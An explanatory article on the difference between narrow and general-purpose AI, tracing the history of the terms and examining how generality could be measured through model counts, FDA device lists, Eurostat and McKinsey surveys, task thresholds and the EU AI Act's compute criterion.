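# Measuring whether AI is becoming more general, and why "AI" names both narrow and general systems

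## What narrow and general AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do work for which people use their intelligence, and the machines themselves are also called AI. Some do a single job, while others take on almost any job a user can describe. People often say that AI systems are becoming more general, meaning that one system can now handle a wider range of tasks than earlier ones could. This claim is hard to assess without knowing which systems it refers to and what counts as a range of tasks.

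A bank might run both kinds of system today. Its fraud detector takes the record of a card payment, with the amount, merchant, location and customer's recent spending, and estimates the probability that someone other than the cardholder made the payment. The bank holds the payment if that probability is above a certain threshold. The detector can't write to the customer or assess a mortgage application, because it can only take payment records as input and output a probability of fraud.

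A customer can use ordinary language to ask the bank's chatbot to explain what a standing order is, translate the explanation into Polish and then help with a child's algebra. No engineer has to rebuild anything between these tasks. But the chatbot may state something false in fluent prose, and it has no information about the customer's account unless the bank connects it to the records. An employee could also describe a payment to the chatbot and ask whether it looks like fraud. The chatbot would answer, but that does not show it can identify fraud as well as the detector.

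A task is a job with an input and an output that someone can judge, such as spotting fraudulent payments. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, give the example of telling cars from motorbikes in photographs, and they note that one dataset can yield several tasks. A bank's payment records, for instance, could also be used to predict next month's spending. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so people can compare systems on the same work.

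A model is the mathematical function that training produces. A system is the model together with everything its operator puts around it, such as the data feed, the chat window, the threshold for holding a payment and any filters. GPT is a family of models, and ChatGPT is a system that runs on them. The difference matters for claims about generality because an operator can make a narrow system from a very flexible model by blocking most requests, as a bank might do with a chatbot that refuses algebra questions.

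Both of the bank's systems may well use deep learning, the training of neural networks that have many layers. A neural network consists of simple arithmetical units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* describes how, in a vision system, layers near the input learn to respond to lines and colours, and later layers to the windows, doors and street signs that those lines make up, although nobody programmed the network to look for any of them. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next, and then adapt to follow instructions.

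So the fraud detector is narrow even though the method used to build it is general. Triguero and colleagues, who call such narrow systems "fixed-purpose", observe that experts often apply the same classification technique to one dataset after another with only minor adjustments. But they need enough data for each new task, and nothing the previous system learned carries over, so every resulting system is narrow.

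### General-purpose systems and AGI

A general-purpose system is one that users can apply to many different kinds of task without rebuilding it. That definition concerns the variety of uses and has no human yardstick in it. A system could satisfy it while doing every one of its tasks worse than a ten-year-old. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, so it does compare the machine with human cognition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio keeps the two apart. Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that already exist and whose capabilities have been rising for a decade, and treats human-level capability across a broad spectrum of cognition as a further stage, likely if the trends continue. (Legislators have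 written definitions of their own, both of AI systems and of general-purpose AI.)

Generality also comes in degrees. Triguero and colleagues describe a system that faces *N* tasks at a given time and *K* more later. They call it "closed-world" if it can do only the original *N* and its developers must retrain the whole system to add a task. If it can take on the later tasks, usually with little data about them, they call it "open-world". A closed-world system with a long list of tasks doesn't fit neatly as either narrow or general-purpose, because it has many uses but must be fully retrained for each new one.

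How many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how hard those tasks are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, remark that people are familiar with the savant, who is brilliant at a few things, but hardly anyone thinks of the opposite case, an assistant that can do many kinds of task as long as they are all simple. Both are possible, and a claim that AI is becoming "more general" may actually rest on evidence that it is becoming more capable.

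### How one name came to cover both

The computer scientist John McCarthy is usually credited with the name "artificial intelligence", though Dhar credits Herbert Simon. McCarthy and three colleagues used the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal's premise was that people could describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and this premise did not limit the field to one application at a time.

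The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early attempt at the wider aim. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) represents a problem as a set of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. GPS compared the current object with the goal object, picked a difference between them and looked for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator did not apply to the current object, GPS set a subgoal of changing the object so that it did, and handled that subgoal in the same way.

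In one of their examples, from symbolic logic, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first finds that R is on the wrong side, so it swaps the two sides of the "and" to get "(if not P then Q) and R". The left part still has an "if" where the target has an "or", so GPS uses another rule to replace it, which gives "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q completes the proof.

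Newell and colleagues called GPS "general" because this procedure was separate from any subject matter. When they replaced the logical expressions and rules with algebraic and trigonometric ones, the same program could prove that (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. But someone still had to write down the objects, operators and differences for each new subject, so a user could not simply give GPS a new kind of problem, as a user can with a chatbot.

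McCarthy (1971) drew the contrast between narrow and general AI decades before today's terms came into use. In a draft of *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, his Turing Award lecture, he wrote that much research had gone into programs for particular activities such as playing chess or proving theorems. He called this work worthwhile but thought the field was neglecting the wider aim. He asked for attention to "a general artificial intelligence" able to tackle any problem a human can.

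McCarthy never published the lecture, and when he returned to the topic in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), he found the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". He gave two reasons why GPS failed as a general solver. Problems do not in general take the form of turning one expression into another, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them cannot be reduced to rules for such transformations. But he credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. The first symptom he gave of AI's wider lack of generality was that a small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting it from the data structures up.

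Meanwhile much of the field had turned to expert systems, programs that apply rules which engineers collect from human specialists in one domain. MYCIN, a medical program, used many rules to identify, from symptoms and laboratory results, which bacterium was making a patient ill. McCarthy pointed out that it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow within the body. He used canning to illustrate the limits of such programs. Suppose a can is "sterile" if it is sealed and contains no living bacteria. Such a program could apply this definition only to bacteria it had listed one by one, so it could not work out that heating a sealed can would sterilise it, although this is obvious to a person with much less knowledge of infections than MYCIN contained.

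Expert systems also took a lot of work to build. Dhar reports that collaborations between specialists and engineers could last years or decades, and that rules that made sense on their own often produced odd results when combined with many others. From the late 1980s the field moved towards machine learning, in which a program learns relationships from examples. To predict pneumonia, researchers would collect records of patients with and without the disease, choose the features that might matter and let the program find the combination that predicted it best. This removed much of the work of writing rules, but each program still predicted only one thing. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes much greater progress on specific tasks such as chess, diagnosis and forecasting than on human-like intelligence.

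The term "artificial general intelligence" seems to have two independent origins. One is *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. He added that they need not be conscious. Triguero and colleagues, by contrast, list consciousness among the things that separate AGI from general-purpose systems, so the term's meaning remains unsettled.

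The term's second origin put it into circulation. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". He knew this would be too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and IBM dates it to 2007.) The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel disliked "strong AI", partly because philosophers used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed dismissive of programs such as the chess player Deep Blue. "Narrow AI" remained in use as the opposite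 of "AGI". Even then, Goertzel had doubts about the word "general", since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Pretrained models complicated this distinction. Their developers train one model on broad data before anyone has decided what it is for. Bommasani and colleagues named such models "foundation models", and Triguero and colleagues quote their definition, which requires that people can adapt the model to "a wide range of downstream tasks". An LLM's training task is narrow, since it only has to predict the next piece of text. Dhar relays a conjecture that LLMs gained other abilities because text was plentiful and free, and because predicting it well required learning a great deal about the world. People could now use a single model for conversation, documents and computer code, though nobody had trained it explicitly for each. Such a model is not narrow,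 but its range of uses does not establish whether it is AGI, because that depends on how it compares with people.

### Is "AGI" a historical artefact?

In an online discussion, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, called "AGI" a historical artefact. He said the term came from a time when disappointed hopes had made researchers wary of pursuing general intelligence and they had to craft every AI system by hand for its application. The few who still pursued it needed a word to set themselves apart. Now that AI systems are "already increasingly general", he argued, it would be better to talk about the specific cognitive capabilities that a system has or lacks.

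Sotala's history fits Goertzel's book better than Gubrud's paper, which was about weapons and took no side between schools of AI research. It also overstates how much of AI was hand-crafted, because machine learning was well established by 2002, though people still chose the features. His main point does not depend on either detail. He said LLMs are general in an odd sense, in that developers can train them to do a huge variety of things, but the models do not learn widely once they are running. At the time, he could describe them as expert programmers that kept losing at noughts and crosses. Few people ten years earlier would have expected one system to fit both descriptions, and Sotala took this as a sign that "human-level intelligence" is a poor way to categorize possible systems. A system might become powerful and dangerous in some domains while remaining far below people in others, and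 anyone who asks only when AGI will arrive could miss it.

One reply objected to the phrase "increasingly general" because many useful AI systems remain very narrow. Some systems are becoming more general, it argued, but the distinction between narrow and general AI is still useful. This is a good objection to the claim that all AI systems are becoming more general. It is a weaker objection to Sotala's case against "AGI", since we can keep distinguishing narrow systems from general-purpose ones while dropping the comparison with a human mind.

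In the same reply, the writer considered defending the sweeping version by reserving the name "AI" for LLMs and their relatives and calling the rest statistics. The writer rejected this because the narrow systems also use deep learning, on a smaller scale, and many have the same network design as LLMs. The exchange leaves open whether the trend towards generality holds for all the systems that people call AI or only some, and whether the methods that a chatbot may share with a fraud detector justify putting both in one category.

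## Which systems to count, and what share are general

"AI is becoming more general" can be a claim about the most general system in existence, which may do more kinds of task than any earlier one. It can also be a claim about the typical system, which may be very different from the most general one. Or it can mean that the AI system someone uses today usually has a wider range than the one they would have used a few years ago. The objection that many useful AI systems are still narrow is about the typical system, and it can be true even if the latest chatbot has a wider range than any earlier system.

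### A worked example

Suppose that in year 1 the world has 100 AI systems, of which two can do 20 tasks each and the other 98 can do one each. In year 2 it has 200 systems, of which six can do 60 tasks each and the other 194 can do one each. Over the same period, the general systems' share of all use rises from 10% to 50%. The example assumes that someone has already counted each system's tasks.

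| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks any system can do | 20 | 60 |
| Median tasks per system | 1 | 1 |
| Mean tasks per system | 1.38 | 2.77 |
| Share of systems that are general | 2% | 3% |
| Mean tasks per system, weighted by use | 2.9 | 30.5 |

To weight by use, we multiply each group's number of tasks by its share of use and add the results. In year 1 this gives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and in year 2 it gives 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 1 = 30.5.

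The best system's range has tripled, but the median, the middle value when systems are ordered by number of tasks, is still 1. It would stay at 1 until general systems made up half of the total. The mean doubles, but the six general systems account for 360 of the 554 tasks in year 2. The mean can also fall without any system becoming narrower. If year 2 had 1,200 one-task systems instead of 194, the mean would be 1.29, which is lower than in year 1.

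The use-weighted mean rises most because general systems can do more tasks and also account for a larger share of use. If they had tripled their range but kept 10% of use, the mean would be 6.9. If they had grown to half of all use but could still do only 20 tasks each, it would be 10.5. So this measure can rise a lot without any technical progress, as people switch to general systems that already exist.

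The choice of sample matters as much as the choice of average. A researcher with data only on LLMs would see only the two general systems in year 1 and the six in year 2. In that sample, the median rises from 20 to 60, and every system is general in both years. Leaderboards that rank only LLMs can likewise support a claim about the best system, but not about what share of AI systems are general.

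### Models, products and units of use

The share of AI systems that are general depends on whether we count each model or each product as one system. A bank's app might contain a speech recogniser, a program that reads photographed cheques, a fraud detector and an LLM. If we count models, these are four systems, one of them general, but if we count products, the app is one general system. Counting products can also lower the share. If forty companies each restrict the same LLM to a single job, such as summarising leases, there are forty narrow products but only one model, which is general.

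Counting models suits a claim about what developers know how to build, while counting products suits a claim about what buyers can do with them. The two counts can also change independently. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in the Brookings Institution essay *The myth of the monolith*, write that customer-service chatbots increasingly use generative models, which produce text, images or other content, for classification, retrieval and personalisation as well as dialogue, where companies once needed separate models. A customer might notice no difference, because the product would do the same range of tasks as before even if the model inside it handled more of them.

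Families of models are also hard to count. Kerry and Mishra list QwenCoder, QwenMath, QwenAudio and QwenImage among the domain-specific models that the Chinese company Alibaba has released. They also mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, and conclude that developers are building narrower and broader models at the same time. Whoever does the counting has to decide whether to treat the Qwen releases as four narrow systems or as part of one broad family.

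Measuring use also requires choosing a unit. Suppose that each day a bank's fraud detector checks a million payments and its chatbot has 20,000 conversations. If each check and each conversation counts as one use, the chatbot accounts for about 2% of the total. If we instead count the minutes people spend with each system, the chatbot accounts for nearly all of them, because people spend no time with the detector when it lets a payment through. Public data mostly record something easier to collect, such as whether a firm uses AI.

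### Released models and downloads

Public lists of models probably miss many narrow systems. A bank that trains a fraud detector for its own use has little reason to announce it, while a company that trains an LLM usually wants customers to hear about it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of notable models and records each one's domain, such as language, vision or games. It selects models for reasons such as a record benchmark result, many citations or wide use, so the database is a record of prominent models over time, not a sample of all models in use. The domain also doesn't show how general a model is, because a program that only translates and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject both belong to the language domain. Growth in the number of language models could therefore come from either kind.

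Kerry and Mishra instead collected data from Papers with Code, a website that recorded the best results on machine-learning benchmarks, and sorted more than 20,000 tasks into domains and subdomains. Their data are useful evidence of how varied AI research is, but they count tasks rather than systems, so one LLM with results on 500 tasks would add as much as 500 narrow models with one result each. The data are also denser after 2015, when benchmarks multiplied, so some of the apparent growth in AI's abilities may come from researchers testing more tasks.

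Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has the opposite problem to Epoch's selective database because almost anyone can upload a model. A model abandoned years ago can stay on the site and count as much as a popular one. Counting downloads gives abandoned models less weight but introduces other errors. An automatic test may download the same small model hundreds of times, while a company may download a large one once and run it for a million customers. The public also can't download the models that run ChatGPT, so a ranking by downloads leaves out the general-purpose system that most people have heard of.

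### Approved medical devices

Narrow systems are much easier to find where the law requires approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a list of those that use AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the September 2026 version, which had 1,614 entries. The FDA authorised 18 of these devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, and Alshahrani estimates that annual authorisations grew by about 35% a year over that period. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

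Many of these devices do a single job. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised software that checks CT scans for a suspected blockage of a large blood vessel and notifies the stroke team. That decision created a new device category, in which manufacturers have since obtained 85 more clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) stated in June that the agency did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reported the same for all 1,614 devices in September, and added that none ran on an LLM.

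The share of LLM-based systems on this list appears to be zero, after a decade in which narrow ones multiplied. This is strong evidence against the idea that every branch of AI is turning to general-purpose systems, but the law makes it hard for such systems to get onto the list. About 96% of entries came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, including in its intended use. A system with no particular intended use is hard to compare in this way. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also excluded software for administrative support, and some software that advises clinicians, from the definition of a device. A hospital could therefore use an LLM to draft letters every day without it appearing on the list.

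This may change soon. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients, though this status does not permit the company to sell it. The FDA (2026) has also asked for comments by October 19 on how to regulate generative devices.

Generative AI can still be narrow. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Ruiz and Lotter, 2025) found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data, none of which involved LLMs. Alshahrani notes that scanners commonly use AI to reconstruct images or remove noise from them. Denoising software generates an image, but it is as narrow as the stroke alert.

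Each entry on the list is an authorisation, so a manufacturer adds another entry when it gets a new version of a product cleared. Alshahrani matched product names and reduced the 1,614 entries to 1,195 distinct devices. Ruiz and Lotter's 1,016 authorisations covered 736 distinct devices, according to AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*. About a quarter of Alshahrani's entries fall under the product codes for ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment, so an entry may be a whole scanner that contains some AI.

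Double counting usually makes a total too large, but here it may also hide a system that is becoming broader. Aidoc has 35 entries under six product names. Its triage software flags urgent scans, and most of the entries are successive clearances of that software for different medical findings. On the list these look like many narrow devices, while a hospital may see one product that can recognise more and more conditions. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, reports that in 2026 Aidoc also obtained clearance for a triage tool that uses a foundation model. The FDA's list does not yet mark such devices, although the agency has said it will explore ways to tag them.

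A field can also cover more tasks without any one system doing so. The FDA assigns each device to a medical specialty, and the number of specialties with new AI devices rose from 10 in 2020–2022 to 16 from 2023 onwards. Alshahrani attributes much of the growth outside radiology to products such as polyp detectors for colonoscopy, home tests for sleep apnoea and software for reading heart recordings. Manufacturers could produce the same increase by building only one-task devices for new tasks, so it doesn't show that individual devices are becoming more general.

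Measuring growth from old copies of the list is also risky, because the FDA adds past decisions later. IntuitionLabs points out that the list had 691 devices in October 2023, whereas the September 2026 version contains 807 decisions up to the same date. Comparing the old total with the new 1,614 suggests growth by a factor of 2.3, but the newer version alone gives a factor of 2.0. Counts differ even for a single year. For 2024, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found 253 devices in an earlier version of the list, Alshahrani found 235 in the later one, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public documents.

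None of this measures use. Lee and Youn (2026) note in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that authorisation does not mean adoption. An authorised device might run in a thousand hospitals or in none.

### Firms' use of AI by technology

Measuring adoption requires asking users. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, collects data on AI from firms with at least 10 employees. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of these firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. Eurostat also records which kinds of AI technology firms use. The table combines its figures for 2025 from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), for 2024 from EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, and for 2023 from TechRound and TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).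 We calculated the 2023 figure for generating language and the 2024 figure for any AI by subtracting reported changes.

| Share of EU firms using AI for | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any purpose | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Analysing written language | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Generating written or spoken language | 2.1% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| Turning speech into machine-readable form | 2.5% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
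| Generating pictures, video or audio | – | – | 9.5% |

In 2023 the most common use was software that automates workflows or helps with decisions, at 3%. By 2025 the four most common uses all involved language, images or sound, as we would expect if firms were taking up general-purpose chatbots. But Eurostat categorises AI by function, and narrow and general systems can both perform most of these functions. To learn what guests think, a hotel might use a small classifier that only marks reviews as positive or negative, or it might paste the reviews into a chatbot. Both count as analysing written language with AI.

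The table gives indirect evidence about breadth, because a firm can use several technologies. If we add the three language and speech rows and divide by the share of firms using any AI, we get the average number of these functions per AI-using firm. It was about 0.9 in 2023, 1.3 in 2024 and 1.4 in 2025, so firms that use AI seem to be using it for more things. They could be doing this with one general system or several narrow ones, and Eurostat's figures don't show which.

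The row for pictures, video and audio is missing before 2025, probably because Eurostat changed its categories. The third most common technology in 2024 was speech recognition, at 4.8%. If firms had been able to report picture generation separately that year, its share could have been at most 4.8%, and it would have grown by at least 4.7 percentage points to reach 9.5% in 2025. But The Sofia Globe reports that the second-largest increase was 3.4 points, for language generation. These figures are consistent only if Eurostat had no comparable figure for picture generation in 2024. A reader who compared the two years' lists of top technologies might think that firms had suddenly started using image generators.

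Each firm also counts once, whatever its size. Euronews (2025) reports that 42% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in 2024, against just over 13% of all firms in the survey, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI must be higher than the share of firms that use it. Respondents can also only report the AI they know about. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, gives chatbots, facial recognition and autonomous robots as examples of AI, and reports that 20.2% of Irish firms used AI in 2025. A shop manager who thinks of those examples may forget the fraud detector that the shop's card processor runs, which would make narrow systems look rarer than they are.

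### The gap between generative AI and all AI

The consultancy McKinsey surveys companies about their use of generative AI separately from their use of AI of any kind. Kerry and Mishra use one of these surveys to report that the gap between the two shares fell from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. They also say that the share of companies using generative AI rose from 55% to 78% in that time, but those are McKinsey's figures for AI of any kind. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025) puts generative AI at 33% in 2023, which is 22 points below the 55% for any AI. For 2024, IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* gives 78% for any AI and 71% for generative AI, which matches the reported gap of 7 points.

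McKinsey ran two surveys in 2024. McKinsey's *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024) gives the generative AI figure from the first survey, and Tech Brew's *McKinsey* (2025) dates the second to July.

| McKinsey survey | Any AI | Generative AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 55% | 33% | 22 |
| Early 2024 | 72% | 65% | 7 |
| July 2024 | 78% | 71% | 7 |
| June–July 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |

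The latest gap in this series is 9 points, slightly wider than in 2024. Nearly all of the narrowing happened in the ten months between the 2023 survey and the first 2024 survey. McKinsey's description of its 2025 chart gives 2024 figures of 72% for any AI and 71% for generative AI, but these come from different surveys, so subtracting them would wrongly give a gap of 1 point.

The gap is the share of respondents whose organisations use AI but not generative AI, so it doesn't measure how many use specialised AI. A bank that has run a fraud detector since 2015 stops counting towards the gap once its staff regularly use a chatbot, even if the detector keeps running. The share of organisations with some non-generative AI could have been anywhere from 22% to 55% in 2023, and anywhere from 9% to 88% in 2025. These ranges allow for either a large rise or a large fall in the use of specialised AI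 between the two surveys.

Kerry and Mishra see the narrowing as a sign that generative tools are taking over work that specialised systems used to do. This may be happening, but the gap would also narrow if organisations kept all their old systems and added a chatbot. The figures support the more limited claim that, among organisations using any AI, the share using generative AI rose from 60% in 2023 to about 90% in 2024 and stayed at about that level in 2025.

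McKinsey's definition of AI use has also changed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) lists four versions since 2017 in a footnote. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it had to have built at least one AI capability into its processes or products, and from 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function. Since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in at least one function. The generative AI figure for 2024 already measured regular use, so the 2024 gap compares adoption of AI with regular use of generative AI. An organisation that had adopted a chatbot but rarely used it could therefore count towards the AI figure but not the generative AI figure. By 2025 both figures measured regular use, so the change in the gap from 7 to 9 points is too small to tell us much.

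McKinsey's samples differ even more from Eurostat's. For 2025, McKinsey reports that 88% of respondents' organisations used AI, while Eurostat reports 20% of firms. Eurostat's figure covers EU firms with 10 or more employees, most of which are small. McKinsey surveys individuals around the world about their organisations, and in 2026 more than a third of the respondents in its AI results by company size worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the other, so a trend line from one to the other would not show how AI use changed.

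In 2026, when the share using any AI was 89%, Tinkoff and colleagues also broke AI down by type of tool. They set aside a small group of "high performers", whose organisations attributed substantial profits to AI. Among the other 1,429 respondents who used AI, 45% said their organisations were scaling chatbots and 24% said they were scaling specialised AI tools. These categories are closer to general-purpose and narrow systems than "generative" and "other" are. But a legal research tool might run on an LLM and still count as specialised, and an organisation that had used a fraud detector in one department for years might not describe itself as scaling it.

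## Counting the tasks a system can do

The example with 100 AI systems started with a known number of tasks for each system. To get this number, a researcher lists some tasks, chooses a test and a pass mark for each, tests the system and counts the passes. To see whether systems are becoming more general, the researcher later gives a newer system the same tests with the same pass marks and compares the counts.

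Suppose a company's system and its successor get these scores, in per cent.

| Task | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | 82 | 90 |
| Translating a letter | 75 | 88 |
| Answering medical questions | 66 | 74 |
| Solving algebra problems | 48 | 72 |
| Writing a short program | 45 | 71 |
| Planning a delivery route | 30 | 41 |
| Spotting fraudulent payments | 20 | 35 |
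| Transcribing speech | 0 | 68 |

The count rises from 5 to 7 with a pass mark of 40, from 2 to 5 with a pass mark of 70, and from 1 to 2 with a pass mark of 80. So the same results can show breadth growing by less than half or more than doubling, depending on the pass mark.

The three new passes at a pass mark of 70 are medical questions, algebra and programming. The earlier system could already do these in part, so the rise in breadth comes from greater capability on familiar tasks. Transcription is the only task the earlier system couldn't do at all, and it isn't counted as a pass at 70.

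The list also has to stay the same. If the researcher adds twelve tasks before testing the later system, and that system passes 14 out of 20, some of the increase comes from the longer list. But a fixed list becomes less useful over time. Once a system passes everything on it, the count can't rise, and the list leaves out any task that people started giving to AI later.

### Task lists and thresholds

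How many tasks a system must do to count as general became a legal question when the European Union drafted its AI Act. A 2022 draft covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as recognising images or answering questions. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) warned that this might include even linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. In a survey of EU start-ups they cite, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13% weren't sure.

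Uuk and colleagues also collected alternative definitions, including two that Moës drafted in 2022. Under the one Moës preferred, a system is general-purpose if it scores above an unspecified percentage on an official EU test suite for generality. The other, which he offered as a temporary solution, relies on judgement instead of test results. It counts a system as general-purpose if people can reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of tasks (for example, ten or more) from an official EU list without substantial modification.

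No official EU list of tasks existed, so Uuk and colleagues suggested sources for one. O\*NET, a database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and groups work into about 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has 213 tasks, such as identifying the legal moves in a chess position. Ten tasks would be about 5% of BIG-bench, 3% of the O\*NET activities or 0.05% of its task statements, so a threshold means little until someone has chosen the list.

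Uuk and colleagues compare four approaches to deciding whether a system is general-purpose, which they call quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence. The quantity approach counts the distinct tasks a system could do, as in Moës's temporary definition. It is easy to understand, but specialists would have to keep the list of tasks up to date, and a developer could try to stay just below the threshold.

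Performance is how well the system does the tasks. A rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory finish a complex report, but badly, so counting the tasks it could attempt would overstate its ability. Many benchmarks exist, but regulators would have to agree on a satisfactory score for each task, and a developer could make a system fail on purpose. In practice, quantity and performance work best as parts of one measure, because counting tasks requires pass marks and scoring performance requires a list of tasks.

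Adaptability is how easily a system takes on new tasks, whether from a few examples, from instructions alone or after some further training. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3, could use GPT-3 for other tasks by writing particular prompts. A face recogniser can't be given new tasks this way.

Emergence is the appearance of new abilities as developers increase a model's size, data or computation. A network with 100 billion parameters may do tasks that a network of the same design with one billion can't. Even the developers may not know everything a model can do, so the number of tasks it passes in testing is only a minimum for the number it can do. Uuk and colleagues think emergence alone is a poor test of whether a system is general-purpose, since most of the evidence came from LLMs and a system that shows no emergent abilities may still be general-purpose.

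They recommend treating a system as general-purpose if it exceeds an agreed threshold on any of the four. This would make the rules harder to evade, but a trend in the number of such systems would be difficult to interpret, because a system that already does fifty tasks and one that does two but learns quickly would both count.

### The legal definition in the EU

The final AI Act came into force in August 2024 without a task list or a test suite. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The legislators did not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or what makes two tasks distinct.

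In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concluded that a precise list of required tasks was not feasible because general-purpose models have too many uses. It also wanted a condition that developers could check easily. Under its indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers perform, and if it can generate language (written or spoken), or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because it lets models communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other kind of output does.

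Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training an LLM takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters would therefore reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with ten billion after about 1.7 trillion. The Commission chose the threshold to match a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act. According to this recital, models with at least a billion parameters should count as significantly general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", as LLM developers do when they train a model to predict what comes next.

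Compute is only a stand-in for breadth because it measures how much arithmetic went into training, regardless of its purpose. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and gives nine examples of models that are not general-purpose, eight of which used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. One only transcribes speech, and another only increases the resolution of images. A chess program and a weather model fail the criterion because they don't generate the right kind of output, but the transcription model meets it and is still too narrow to be general-purpose.

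The European Commission therefore does not treat a model as general-purpose if it meets the criterion but cannot perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it may accept a model that performs such a range without meeting the criterion. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines are not legally binding. In a dispute, the parties would still have to argue about the range of distinct tasks the model can perform.

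The Commission has already raised the threshold once, from 10²² FLOP in the consultation draft to 10²³ in the final version, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts. It did so because the smaller models among its reference examples came from non-commercial groups that had trained them only for research. A model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP would have met the compute condition in the draft but not in the final version, though its abilities would be the same. The definition of general-purpose models seems to have been stable. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, began to apply in July 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the definition and still gives the threshold as 10²³.

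When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been. An increase in this count would show that developers were training more large models, but would not show whether any of them could do more kinds of task than earlier ones. The count would also exclude a smaller model that became broader through better training data.

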